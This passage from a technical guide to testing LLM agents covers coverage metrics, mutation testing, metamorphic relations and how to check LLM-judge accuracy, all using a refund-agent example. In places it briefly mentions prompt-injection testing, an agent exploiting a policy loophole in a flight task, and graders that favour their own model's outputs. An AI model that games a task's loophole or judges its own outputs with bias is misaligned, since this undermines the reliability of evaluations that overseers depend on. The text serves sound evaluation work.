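Later studies found neuron coverage misleading. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that earlier methods had found faults because they searched for inputs that fool a network, and probably not because they raised coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found in their experiments that test suites with higher neuron coverage found fewer defects and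 contained inputs that were less natural. A team that calls a commercial model couldn't use the measure anyway, because it can't see the model's neurons.

### Five coverage measures for agents

Bhardwaj instead proposes measuring what the agent does. Each of the five measures below is a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the transcripts of all trials in a suite.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
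| Tool coverage | Tools that the agent called, divided by tools it has |
| Decision-path coverage | Different sequences of actions and tool calls seen, divided by an estimate of how many are possible |
| State-space coverage | 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of different simplified states seen and λ is the number expected for this kind of agent |
| Boundary coverage | Extreme values of tool parameters that the trials tried, divided by all such extremes |
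| Model coverage | Models tested, divided by models the agent is meant to support |

If an agent has 10 tools and the trials use 3, tool coverage is 3/10, or 0.30. The other seven could be broken without affecting the results. The coverage figure does not show which tools were unused, and it matters whether they include the identity check or only a rarely used report. A tool also counts as covered after one trivial call, even a mistaken one, such as the refund agent paying the wrong customer.

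The refund agent has six tools. The original headphones task can use all of them except the handover to a person, for a tool coverage of 5/6, or 0.83. Adding a task with a $140 order raises coverage to 1, but the suite could still have no customers whom the agent should refuse.

Bhardwaj introduces boundary coverage partly to make up for this weakness. It would lead the shop to test refunds close to $0 and $100, but not an order on day 30 or 31, because the order's age is not a parameter of the refund tool.

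Nobody knows how many decision paths are possible, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area, including unseen ones. If d is the number of different paths seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, the estimated total is d + f₁²/(2f₂). Suppose the refund agent's trials show 12 paths, of which 4 occurred once and 2 occurred twice. The estimate is 12 + 16/4 = 16, and coverage is 12/16, or 0.75. If the next trial reveals a new path, the estimate becomes 13 + 25/4 = 19.25, and coverage falls to 0.68 even though the suite has explored more. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can happen in small suites.

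The total is the geometric mean of the five numbers (the fifth root of their product), so a zero on any measure makes the total zero. Under Bhardwaj's merge rule, a person reviews the change if the total is below a minimum that the team has set. Bhardwaj also argues that a suite with higher coverage should find more faults, but the argument depends on assumptions about how faults are distributed. People once expected the same of neuron coverage. It is safer to use the measures to find gaps than to treat them as a target. For example, the shop can list the tools that no trial has called and use the list to decide which tasks to write next. The team can make this list from saved transcripts, without running more trials.

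### Damaging the agent on purpose

Coverage records what happened during the tests, but not whether a test would have failed if something had gone wrong. Mutation testing checks this. In ordinary software, a tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. The 192 small changes to tool code in the replay experiments described earlier were mutants of this kind. In Xiong and colleagues' ten agents, the existing tests killed only 34% of mutants in the code that depends on the model's output, less than the 44% of lines they ran.

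Bhardwaj extends the method to the parts of an agent that are not code:

- In the prompt, a mutation can swap a word for a synonym, reorder the instructions, insert irrelevant text or delete an instruction.
- Among the tools, it can remove one, change their order in the list or make a description misleading.
- The model can be replaced by a comparable one or by an older or weaker version.
- The text supplied to the model can be cut short, reordered or padded with irrelevant documents.

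A good agent should still work when a word is replaced with a synonym, but deleting an instruction should usually change its behaviour in a way the suite detects. Swapping in a weaker model directly tests whether a regression suite has become too easy.

Suppose the shop deletes the sentence "Refund only goods bought within the last 30 days" from the refund agent's prompt. If every task in the suite involves a customer who deserves a refund, the damaged agent passes them all and the mutant survives. The shop learns that no task tests the time limit, so it adds the one about the headphones bought 31 days ago.

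The shop then runs the new task ten times with each version. The original agent correctly refuses all ten times, and the damaged agent refuses eight times. Two failures are too few to show that the deletion caused them. If the deletion had no effect and the failures fell at random, both would occur in the damaged agent's trials 24% of the time. If the shop instead ran 100 trials with each version, and the original agent correctly refused 100 times and the damaged agent 80, the corresponding chance would be less than one in a million, and the shop could count the mutant as killed.

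In ordinary mutation testing, one failed test is enough to kill a mutant. Applied to agents, that rule would give a test suite credit for random failures. The refund agent succeeds 98% of the time, so a suite of 50 tasks would "kill" nearly two in three exact copies of it.

Bhardwaj therefore makes a kill a statistical verdict. A suite kills a mutant if at least one of three things happens on some task:

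- The task's statistical verdict changes, for example from pass to fail.
- The pass rates differ by at least a set minimum, and a statistical test finds that chance is an unlikely explanation.
- Some other feature of the runs, such as their length or the tools used, shifts significantly.

These conditions can still be too generous. If each of 50 tasks had an independent 5% chance of a false kill, the suite would kill a harmless mutant 92% of the time, so the test on each task has to be stricter than usual. A real change in run length may also have no effect on a merge rule that uses only pass rates. To learn whether its merge rule would stop a damaged agent, the shop should count only the kills that would trigger the rule.

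A mutant may also survive because the change does no harm. The refund agent can read the refund policy with a tool, so it may respect the 30-day limit even without the sentence in its prompt. Testers call a mutant "equivalent" if it behaves exactly like the original, and they leave it out of the score. No general method can identify all such mutants. Bhardwaj presumes that a mutant is equivalent if a set number of trials on a set number of tasks shows no significant difference. But if the shop runs those trials on its own suite, and the suite has no late orders, it will conclude that deleting the time limit is harmless. Leaving that mutant out raises the mutation score, even though the score is meant to reveal gaps like the missing late orders. Somebody therefore has to review the surviving mutants and decide which ones the suite should have caught.

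Running one mutant for each of Bhardwaj's 12 types of change 20 times on each of 50 tasks takes 12,000 trials. That costs $360 at three cents per trial, as in Bhardwaj's experiments, but $60,000 at $5 per trial. Bhardwaj calculates that a team could save 85% by using only the most informative 30% of the types and stopping as soon as a result is clear, which halves the number of trials. Even so, mutation testing makes more sense as an occasional audit of the suite than as a check on every merge.

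### What open-source projects test

For *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 127,000 test functions from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with such frameworks. They classified samples of 377 and 382 functions by hand according to what each function mainly tested.

| Main subject of the test | Frameworks | Applications |
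|---|---|---|
| Tools and similar resources, such as parsers and databases | 29.7% | 39.2% |
| The model and its planning | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts | About 1% | About 1% |

In older machine-learning projects, by comparison, tests of the model took up 24% to 30% of the effort. Methods designed for varying output were just as rare as tests of prompts. Only 1.1% of the applications' test functions, and none of the frameworks', used DeepEval, a tool in which a language model grades the output. Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers focus on the parts they can reliably control, which is reasonable, but call the neglect of prompts a blind spot. Editing a prompt or updating a model can make an agent worse without making any of the other tests fail.

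The figure for prompts is imprecise, since 1% of a sample of this size is about four functions. It may also be too low. Each function received only one label, so a test of a whole workflow did not count as a test of the prompt inside it. The sample included only Python functions that follow the usual naming convention for unit tests, and a team may well keep its evaluation suite in separate scripts and data files.

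In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) searched more widely, examining the documentation, code, settings and tests of 157 open-source agent projects. Of these, 87% had conventional tests and 50% had some evaluation, benchmark or adversarial material. Only eight projects (5%) had the kind of tests that check for prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file diverts the agent from what its user wanted.

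Half of the projects therefore have something like an evaluation suite, more than the 1% figure might suggest. But Dai and colleagues recorded only whether such material was present, so a single benchmark script counts the same as the suite for Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google. That suite checks whether the agent chooses the expected tools when it delegates work, controls a browser or runs processes in the background.

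## Judging an output when many answers are right

In the broken-headphones task, the refund agent might send two lines or a long apology, and it might read the policy before or after looking up the order. Any of these can be right, so the shop needs ways to judge a trial other than comparing it with a single correct transcript.

### The oracle problem

Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a function that takes a record of what the tester did and how the system responded, and returns true or false. The function can be partial, meaning it gives no verdict in some cases. A probabilistic oracle instead returns a number between 0 and 1.

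Barr and colleagues compare oracles with an imagined perfect one, the ground truth. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so an unsound one lets faulty behaviour through. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so an incomplete one raises false alarms. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

A grader that looks for the words "we have refunded $60" rejects other correct wordings and accepts that wording even when it is false. In practice, teams therefore combine several partial oracles, usually starting with the one that takes the fewest resources to run.

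### Checks on a single trial

Format and rule checks take very little compute. Code can verify that each tool call has valid arguments, that the refund is a positive number and that the reply does not contain another customer's address. A crash counts as a failure in any task. These checks need no knowledge of the case, so they can't detect when a correctly formatted refusal is the wrong decision.

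Checks on the final state take more work, because the shop has to set up a database for each task and specify how it should look afterwards. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) describes such a check as a function that takes the starting and final states and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In a travel task, for instance, it confirms that the reservation exists and has the right passenger's name. A grader that looks only for a $60 refund on the headphones order would pass an agent that also refunded somebody else's order. Comparing the whole database before and after the trial would reveal the extra refund.

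The shop can also write down properties that every acceptable trial must have. For example, total refunds on an order must never exceed what the customer paid, and any amount the agent says it has refunded must match the payments database. The second property catches false claims that a state check alone would miss. Someone who knows the policy has to write these properties, but they then apply to any conversation, even one for which nobody has worked out the right decision. They are better at detecting forbidden actions than missing ones, since an agent that refused every customer would satisfy both properties.

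Because the agent's output varies from run to run, the shop must also decide how many trials have to pass each check. Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish an atomic oracle, which judges one run, from an aggregated oracle, which combines the verdicts on several runs of the same input. They suggest that a strict format rule should hold in every run, but that a majority may be enough for politeness. The shop could fail the agent for one double refund in 100 trials but tolerate one curt reply. When Dobslaw and colleagues examined three popular open-source testing tools in 2025, none could combine verdicts from repeated runs of one input.

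### Relations between trials

Metamorphic testing, which testers of search engines already used, checks how outputs should change when the input changes. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the standard definition. For a system f and two inputs x₁ and x₂, a metamorphic relation has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R(f(x₁), f(x₂))

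If two inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, their outputs must satisfy the relation R. The tester takes an input x₁, transforms it into x₂, runs the system on both and checks whether the outputs satisfy R.

*Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (2022) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. Listing every possible path to check the answer may be infeasible. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest path from a to b must be as long as the one from b to a. A tester can check that without knowing the correct length.

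The shop could use these three relations:

| Relation | Change to the input | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded request | "My headphones arrived broken" becomes "The headphones were already broken when I opened the box" | Same decision, same amount |
| Reordered documents | The agent receives the refund policy, warranty terms and delivery rules in a different order | Same decision, same amount |
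| Changed currency | All amounts, including the agent's $100 limit, become euros at €0.90 to the dollar | Same decision, with €54 in place of $60 |

Here, R compares decisions and payments, not the wording of the replies. Gupta calls such rules action metamorphic relations, which allow the agent to take different steps for the two inputs but require it to reach equivalent final states.

One relation can check any number of inputs without anyone labelling the right answers, as Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable*. But each relation depends on an assumption that may be false. Reordering the documents should leave the decision unchanged only if their order has no meaning. If the agent's instructions give later documents priority over earlier ones, a different decision may be correct. The currency relation does not hold if the tester converts the price but leaves the limit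 at 100. An order of $105 is above the limit, but its equivalent of €94.50 is below it, so a correct agent would violate the relation.

A relation can also hold when the agent is wrong. An agent that refunds everybody in full satisfies all three relations in the table.

### When a violation is only chance

In a deterministic program, a single violation shows that either the program or the relation is wrong. With the refund agent, it may only reflect variation between runs. Suppose the agent decides correctly in 80% of trials with either wording of the complaint and wrongly refuses in the rest. The rewording has no effect, yet two independent trials disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

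A single pair can also hide a real problem. If the agent is right 98% of the time with the original wording but only 80% with the new one, the two trials still agree about 79% of the time (0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20).

For a system that varies, the relation therefore has to compare rates:

|P[f(x₁) ⊨ φ₁] − P[f(x₂) ⊨ φ₂]| ≤ δ

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the conditions for success on the two inputs, such as a refund of $60 and a refund of €54, and δ is the largest difference in success rates the shop will tolerate. The shop runs each input many times and compares the success rates, using the same statistics it uses to compare two versions of the agent. If 98 of 100 trials succeed with one wording and 80 of 100 with the other, the rewording very probably caused the difference.

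Testers of scientific programs already worked this way. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) describes statistical metamorphic testing of health-care simulations and notes that a statistical oracle cannot decide whether a single test case has passed. Research on language models has been slower to adopt this. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* reports that many studies still run each input only once or a few times.

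### What such relations have found

Cho and colleagues applied 36 relations to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 in more than 560,000 tests on tasks such as answering questions and judging sentiment. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests. The researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% to be false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the tool they used, reports that false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% of violations, depending on the relation and the task.

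The most common cause of false alarms was the step that changes the input. In one case, a program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which changed the question too much. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs, for example when the similarity score failed to match two ways of saying "unknown". Testing the refund agent by comparing payments would avoid this second problem, but a garbled complaint would still be a bad test.

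The inputs came from datasets with known answers, so Cho and colleagues could also see what the relations missed. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, but the relation was violated in only about a quarter of those. In the rest, the relation held, often because the model was wrong in the same way both times. In about 11% of all tests, the original answer was right but the relation was violated, and a test that checked only that answer would have missed any fault in the second one.

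Cho and colleagues repeated every violated test until each had run ten times. Only 28% of the violations occurred in all ten runs, and 38% occurred in five or fewer. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, which is reasonable for a survey of 560,000 tests, but it would be a serious concern for a team that blocked a merge after one mismatch. Repetition also did not filter out the false alarms, because an input that the tester has changed badly stays bad on every run. Of the false alarms, 23% recurred every time, compared with 21% of the real faults.

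Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, tested whether decisions stay the same when only the format of the input changes. They gave four commercial document services 1,000 cases, including medical questions and credit decisions, each as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV. In 41% of comparisons, at least one format led to a different decision.

Part of that figure must be chance, because each comparison used one run per format. In the least stable combination of service, dataset and format, only 11% of cases got the same decision in all three runs, even at temperature 0. The accuracy rates are more informative. On a dataset of health-care records, average accuracy was 93% with plain text and 68% with CSV, and statistical tests confirmed that CSV caused more errors. The services used GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long, so the gap may be smaller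 with today's strongest models. Still, if the shop starts sending order records to its agent as CSV, it should run the evaluation suite, just as it would after editing a prompt.

As with server load, individual results can change even when the average barely does. On medical exam questions, the service based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 55% with Markdown and 57% with JSON, but about 16% of its decisions differed between the two formats. Chance may again explain some of these differences. To find out, the shop would have to repeat each task in both formats and compare the rates task by task.

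Gupta's experiments are closer to the refund agent, since they include customer support and grade the final state of a database. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 trials (96.9%) with the original requests, and in 141 of 160 (88.1%) with synonyms, reordered conditions, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. The trials covered only 20 tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

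Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations specific to their product, run them in CI and track the violation rate over time. Tracking the trend makes false alarms less of a problem because, if the test inputs stay the same, a badly built relation should produce roughly as many false alarms after a change as before it. A rise in violations from 18% to 25% is then worth investigating, even if nobody has checked which ones are real.

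### The old version as a reference

The shop can also run the old and new agents on the same tasks and see where their decisions differ. Comparing exact text is useless here, as it is for two trials of the same version. Ma and colleagues suggest testing for consistent behaviour instead. In their example, a model receives 100 differently worded descriptions of the same function, and at least 95% of the programs it writes must work, though their style may vary.

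This comparison doesn't require specifying the right answer, but the old version may have been wrong. If the old agent refused damaged goods after 14 days although the policy allows 30, correcting that error shows up as a difference. The comparison misses the error if both versions make it. The shop therefore has to run trials of both versions and have somebody decide which one was right when they disagree. Bhardwaj combines such baselines with required properties and metamorphic relations so that the verdict doesn't depend on a single kind of check.

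### Grading the result or the steps

In its guide, Anthropic says it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path recorded in its transcript. Anthropic found that tests requiring a particular sequence of tool calls are brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the tests' designers did not expect.

In the headphones task, the agent uses five of its six tools, all except the handover to a person. Those five calls can be made in 120 different orders, and a check that requires a fixed sequence accepts only one.

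Sometimes, however, the steps an agent takes are part of the requirement. Suppose the agent issues a refund without verifying the customer's identity, and the customer happens to be genuine. The database ends up as it should, so a check on the refund alone passes, but the same behaviour would also send money to an impostor. Anthropic's sketch of a refund task therefore includes the identity check among its required tool calls.

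The shop can enforce this without prescribing every step by requiring that the identity check succeed before the refund and that the refund come before the confirmation. These two rules allow 20 of the 120 possible orderings. The grader should also read the result of the identity check, since an agent could run the check, see it fail and pay anyway. Better still, the shop can make the refund tool block payment until the check has succeeded. The rule is then ordinary code that a unit test can cover on every merge.

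Such rules also affect how the shop adds up its grades. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress but risky in a merge rule. If each task has four equally weighted checks (the right refund, a closed ticket, a clear explanation and a completed identity check) and the pass mark is 75%, an agent that never verifies anyone can pass every task. The shop can avoid this by making the identity check compulsory and giving partial credit only for the rest.

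### When the grader is wrong

Bugs in a grader can have a large effect on scores. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks couldn't be reproduced exactly because they involved randomness. After the team fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive agent harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the 53-point increase came from each change.

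A faulty grader can also reverse a ranking. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found such errors in its benchmark of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Several tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. As a result, models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. The shop would make a similar mistake if it allowed refunds up to $100 but its grader accepted only refunds below $100. More trials would not help, because the error goes in the same direction every time.

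The flight-booking task that Opus 4.5 failed by using a loophole is harder to judge. Anthropic considers the solution better for the user, but the airline might disagree. Suppose the shop's policy also allows exchanges for 60 days, and the agent offers one to the customer whose headphones broke on day 31. A grader that accepts only a plain refusal would fail the agent. Before changing the grader, the shop has to decide whether it wants its agent to make such offers. If not, it should change the policy or the agent's instructions.

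All these faults made good behaviour look bad, and someone found them by examining the tasks and transcripts. Undeserved passes are easier to overlook, because a high score gives no reason to investigate. Anthropic therefore advises teams to read transcripts regularly and not to take scores at face value before doing so.

### What a verdict rests on

Reading a transcript settles a disputed grade only if the reader has something to compare it with. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) ask what a tester could cite to defend a pass or a fail. They reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes an oracle or acts as one. Most of the studies concern ordinary software, and the review excludes tests of language models themselves, but the question applies equally to the refund agent.

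Mughal and Bilal identify seven possible sources of authority:

- a specification, meaning an explicit description of what the program should do
- the program's current code or its existing tests
- a separate program that does the same job
- an earlier version of the program
- criteria that a person supplies for the occasion
- the model's own knowledge
- signs of failure that need no explanation, such as a crash

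In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle judged outputs without a specification. This lets a team test undocumented software, but gives them less to point to when someone challenges a result. For example, an oracle based on the current code can detect later changes but not a bug that is already there. Mughal and Bilal present their ranking of sources as a conceptual argument, and did not measure whether verdicts based on a specification are right more often.

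Few of the studies provide that kind of evidence. Only 13 tested their oracles by inserting faults and checking whether the oracles caught them, while 52 compared them with oracles already known to be right. Weak or missing checks were reported as a problem in 38 studies and overly strict ones in 11, though these counts may not match how often the problems occur.

The review also distinguishes the source of a verdict from the method of computing it. The shop's $60 state check and a model that grades the conversation work very differently, but both can be based on the refund policy and the order record. If the shop asks a model whether a refund was right without giving it the policy, the verdict depends on what the model learned about refunds in training, and a manager who disagrees has nothing to check it against. If the shop includes the policy, the model can cite the 30-day limit, and the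 manager can look it up.

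## Using a model as the grader and checking its accuracy

Code can check that the refund agent paid $60, but not whether the agent explained a refusal clearly or was patient with an angry customer. To grade these qualities, teams often use a second language model, which researchers call an LLM judge. Programmers rarely doubt the assertion in a unit test, but a model grader accepts some bad outputs and rejects some good ones, so teams need to check its accuracy too.

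### What the grader receives and returns

The shop sends the grader a prompt with the transcript, the order record, the refund policy and a rubric of statements to mark as true or false. Besides empathy, the rubric in Anthropic's refund task covers whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. Vague statements lead to inconsistent verdicts, so the shop might replace "explained clearly" with "gave the amount and said when the money will arrive".

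Anthropic recommends grading each quality in a separate call. If one call covers them all, the grader's general impression can affect every answer, which is known as the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this as part of a study in which 12 models graded 2,377 student essays. When six cheaper models scored five writing skills in separate calls instead of one, the typical correlation between the scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16, after allowing for real differences between essays.

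Anthropic also advises letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so that it doesn't make something up. The shop should send those transcripts to a person, because dropping them would leave the hardest cases out of the pass rate.

A grader can also give a score instead of a yes or no, but a 7 from one model may not mean the same as a 7 from another. In Sunkavalli's study, the strictest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their scores correlated about equally well with those of human graders. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed with the human graders but failed with one strict model. Averaging repeated calls made a model's scores steadier but no more accurate.

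### Choosing between two replies

A grader can instead read the old and new agents' replies to the same customer and pick the better one. This seems to suit CI, where the team wants to know whether a change made the agent worse, but graders often pick a winner even when the two replies are about equally good.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for the same pair, and in one case 56% did. When the models scored each answer separately, the average gap was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. On average, a majority vote needed 11 votes to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time. This was a hard test for two small models because Yagubyan deliberately chose close pairs and varied their order. But a team also gets close pairs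 when it compares two versions of its agent whose prompts differ by one sentence.

The order in which answers are presented can also affect a grader's choice. The largest recent study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models released between April 2024 and March 2026. It presented each pair in both orders, so a grader with no position bias should choose each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 came very close to that, but GPT-5.4 favoured one position about 58% of the time and Qwen 3 8B about 69%. Qwen was also the most consistent grader, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself, so repeating the same call would not have revealed its bias.

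The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) did this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* and recorded a tie if the winner changed.

Graders' bias towards longer answers seems to be a smaller problem than it was. Studies from 2023 found this bias, but in all 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between extra length and winning was below 0.011. They used only one comparison prompt, so graders given a different rubric could still favour padding.

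Estimates of graders' consistency vary widely. At temperature 0, the graders that Norman and colleagues tested had an average self-agreement of 0.94 on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human preferences. On the same benchmark, *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that its most reliable grader, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. The studies measured consistency differently, and temperature may also explain some of the gap. Earlier work that Norman and colleagues cite found that graders repeated their verdicts over 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

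### Labels from people

To measure its grader's accuracy, the shop can ask two support managers to label a few hundred transcripts as good or bad without seeing the grader's verdicts. The managers settle any disagreements, and the team splits the labelled transcripts at random into two parts. It uses one part to improve the rubric, reading the cases where the grader and the managers disagree, rewriting the rubric and trying again. After several rewrites, the rubric will fit those transcripts better than new ones, so the team measures accuracy on the part it held back.

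It should report two numbers:

- s, the share of good outputs that the grader accepts (its sensitivity)
- t, the share of bad outputs that the grader rejects (its specificity)

Raw accuracy, the share of the grader's verdicts that match the managers', can be high even when the grader is useless. If 98% of the refund agent's outputs are good, a grader that accepts everything is 98% accurate, with s = 1 and t = 0.

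Norman and colleagues similarly argue for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, graders that matched people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance explains only part of that gap. If random guessing matched a third of the labels, as the paper assumes, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.78. The 85% excludes comparisons that people called ties, which probably explains much of the rest.

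Suppose the shop's grader has s = 0.95 and t = 0.80. In 1,000 trials of an agent that is right 98% of the time, the grader rejects 49 of the 980 good outputs and 16 of the 20 bad ones. About three quarters of the failures it reports are false alarms, so developers may come to ignore them, as they do with flaky tests.

The managers' own standards may also change as they work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build graders for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Two at first failed any output containing an item that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Others added criteria when they came across new kinds of failure. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, to be consistent with earlier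 grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading.

This was a small study of one artificial task, and it did not measure how much the drift affected the graders' accuracy. The shop can still guard against drift with little extra work. One participant thought everyone should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The managers could start with a practice batch, agree on the rubric, relabel that batch and only then label the held-back part. If they change the rubric again later, the old labels will no longer be comparable with new ones.

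### Correcting the pass rate

Once the shop knows s and t, it can estimate the true pass rate from the one the grader reports. Let θ be the share of outputs that are really good. The grader accepts a share s of those, and it wrongly accepts a share 1 − t of the rest. The observed pass rate p is therefore

p = sθ + (1 − t)(1 − θ) = (s + t − 1)θ + (1 − t)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

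Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that it is a classic way to estimate how common a condition is when measurements contain errors. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues proposed using it for model graders.

With s = 0.95 and t = 0.80, an observed rate of 86% means a true rate of 0.66/0.75, or 88%. If the agent's true rate then falls to 80%, the observed rate also falls to 80%, because the two kinds of error cancel out at that level. A true fall of 8 points looks like a fall of 6, because the grader shrinks every change by the factor s + t − 1, here 0.75. If s + t were exactly 1, the grader would accept good and bad outputs equally often, and its verdicts would contain no information.

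The shop knows s and t only from a sample of labels, which adds to the uncertainty. If n is the number of graded trials, and the experts have labelled m₁ good outputs and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²t(1 − t)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

Suppose the grader accepts 860 of 1,000 outputs, and the shop measured s on 100 good outputs and t on 100 bad ones. The 95% interval is about 84% to 88% if grader error is ignored, and about 82% to 94% with the correction. Even an unlimited number of trials would leave a margin of about 5 points either way, because most of the uncertainty comes from s. In this case, a rule from Lee and colleagues suggests labelling roughly three good outputs for every bad one.

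In practice, bad outputs are harder to collect than good ones. If 12% of outputs are bad, the managers have to read over 800 to find 100 bad ones. They can't search only the outputs that the grader rejected, because that sample would leave out the failures the grader missed and make t look too high.

The shop could also skip the grader and use the labels directly. At a true rate of 88%, 200 randomly chosen labels give a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Using the same labels to correct a grader with these error rates gives about the same margin, even with unlimited trials. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots, and found that none was accurate enough to beat direct labelling, although GPT-4.1-mini did beat it on an easier benchmark.

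In CI, the shop can reuse s and t for the next version without labelling anything. Uncertainty about s and t matters less when the shop compares two versions, because it affects the size of the change but not its direction. Leaving aside chance variation between trials, the observed fall of 6 points corresponds to a true fall of about 7 to 9 points across the plausible values of s + t − 1.

### When a new version makes new mistakes

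This assumes s and t are the same for both versions. Suppose a prompt edit leads the refund agent to invent plausible-sounding policy rules, and the grader now catches only 40% of bad outputs.

| Version | True pass rate | Share of bad outputs rejected | Observed pass rate | Corrected with the old s and t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 88% | 80% | 86% | 88% |
| New, with the same kinds of mistakes | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
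| New, with invented rules | 80% | 40% | 88% | 91% |

In the last row, the agent has become worse but its score has gone up, and the correction makes the error larger.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same s and t put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with s + t − 1 at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In mathematics the models were nearly tied, and there was no clear difference in how well the grader judged them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

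Two versions of the same agent are probably more alike than two models from different companies. But near ties are common in CI, and the mathematics result suggests that even a small mismatch can then make the worse version look better.

The safest check is to label some of the new version's outputs. The method that worked best in Fiedler's tests, called PPI++, takes the experts' pass rate on that sample and adjusts it:

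estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate on the sample)

Say the managers accept 82 of 100 outputs from the new version, while the grader accepts 89 of the same 100 and 88% of all 1,000. With λ = 1, the estimate is 82 + (88 − 89), or 81%. The method chooses a smaller λ for a poor grader, so the estimate relies more on the experts. In the biology comparison, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but still overstated its lead, at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. It also needs a new random sample of labels for each version, which is too much work for every prompt edit but reasonable when the shop changes the agent's model.

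### Graders and their own outputs

Changing the model raises another concern, because graders may favour text from their own model family. Pombal and colleagues had 12 models grade their own and one another's work against requirements that code could verify. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. For GPT-5 the ratio was 20, but only about 3% of its verdicts were wrong. On instruction-following tests, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were statistically clear. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, the effect shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points, although two Llama models were stricter with their own outputs. A majority vote among five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. In a separate comparison of methods, the bias was much stronger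 when graders chose between two answers than when they checked requirements one at a time.

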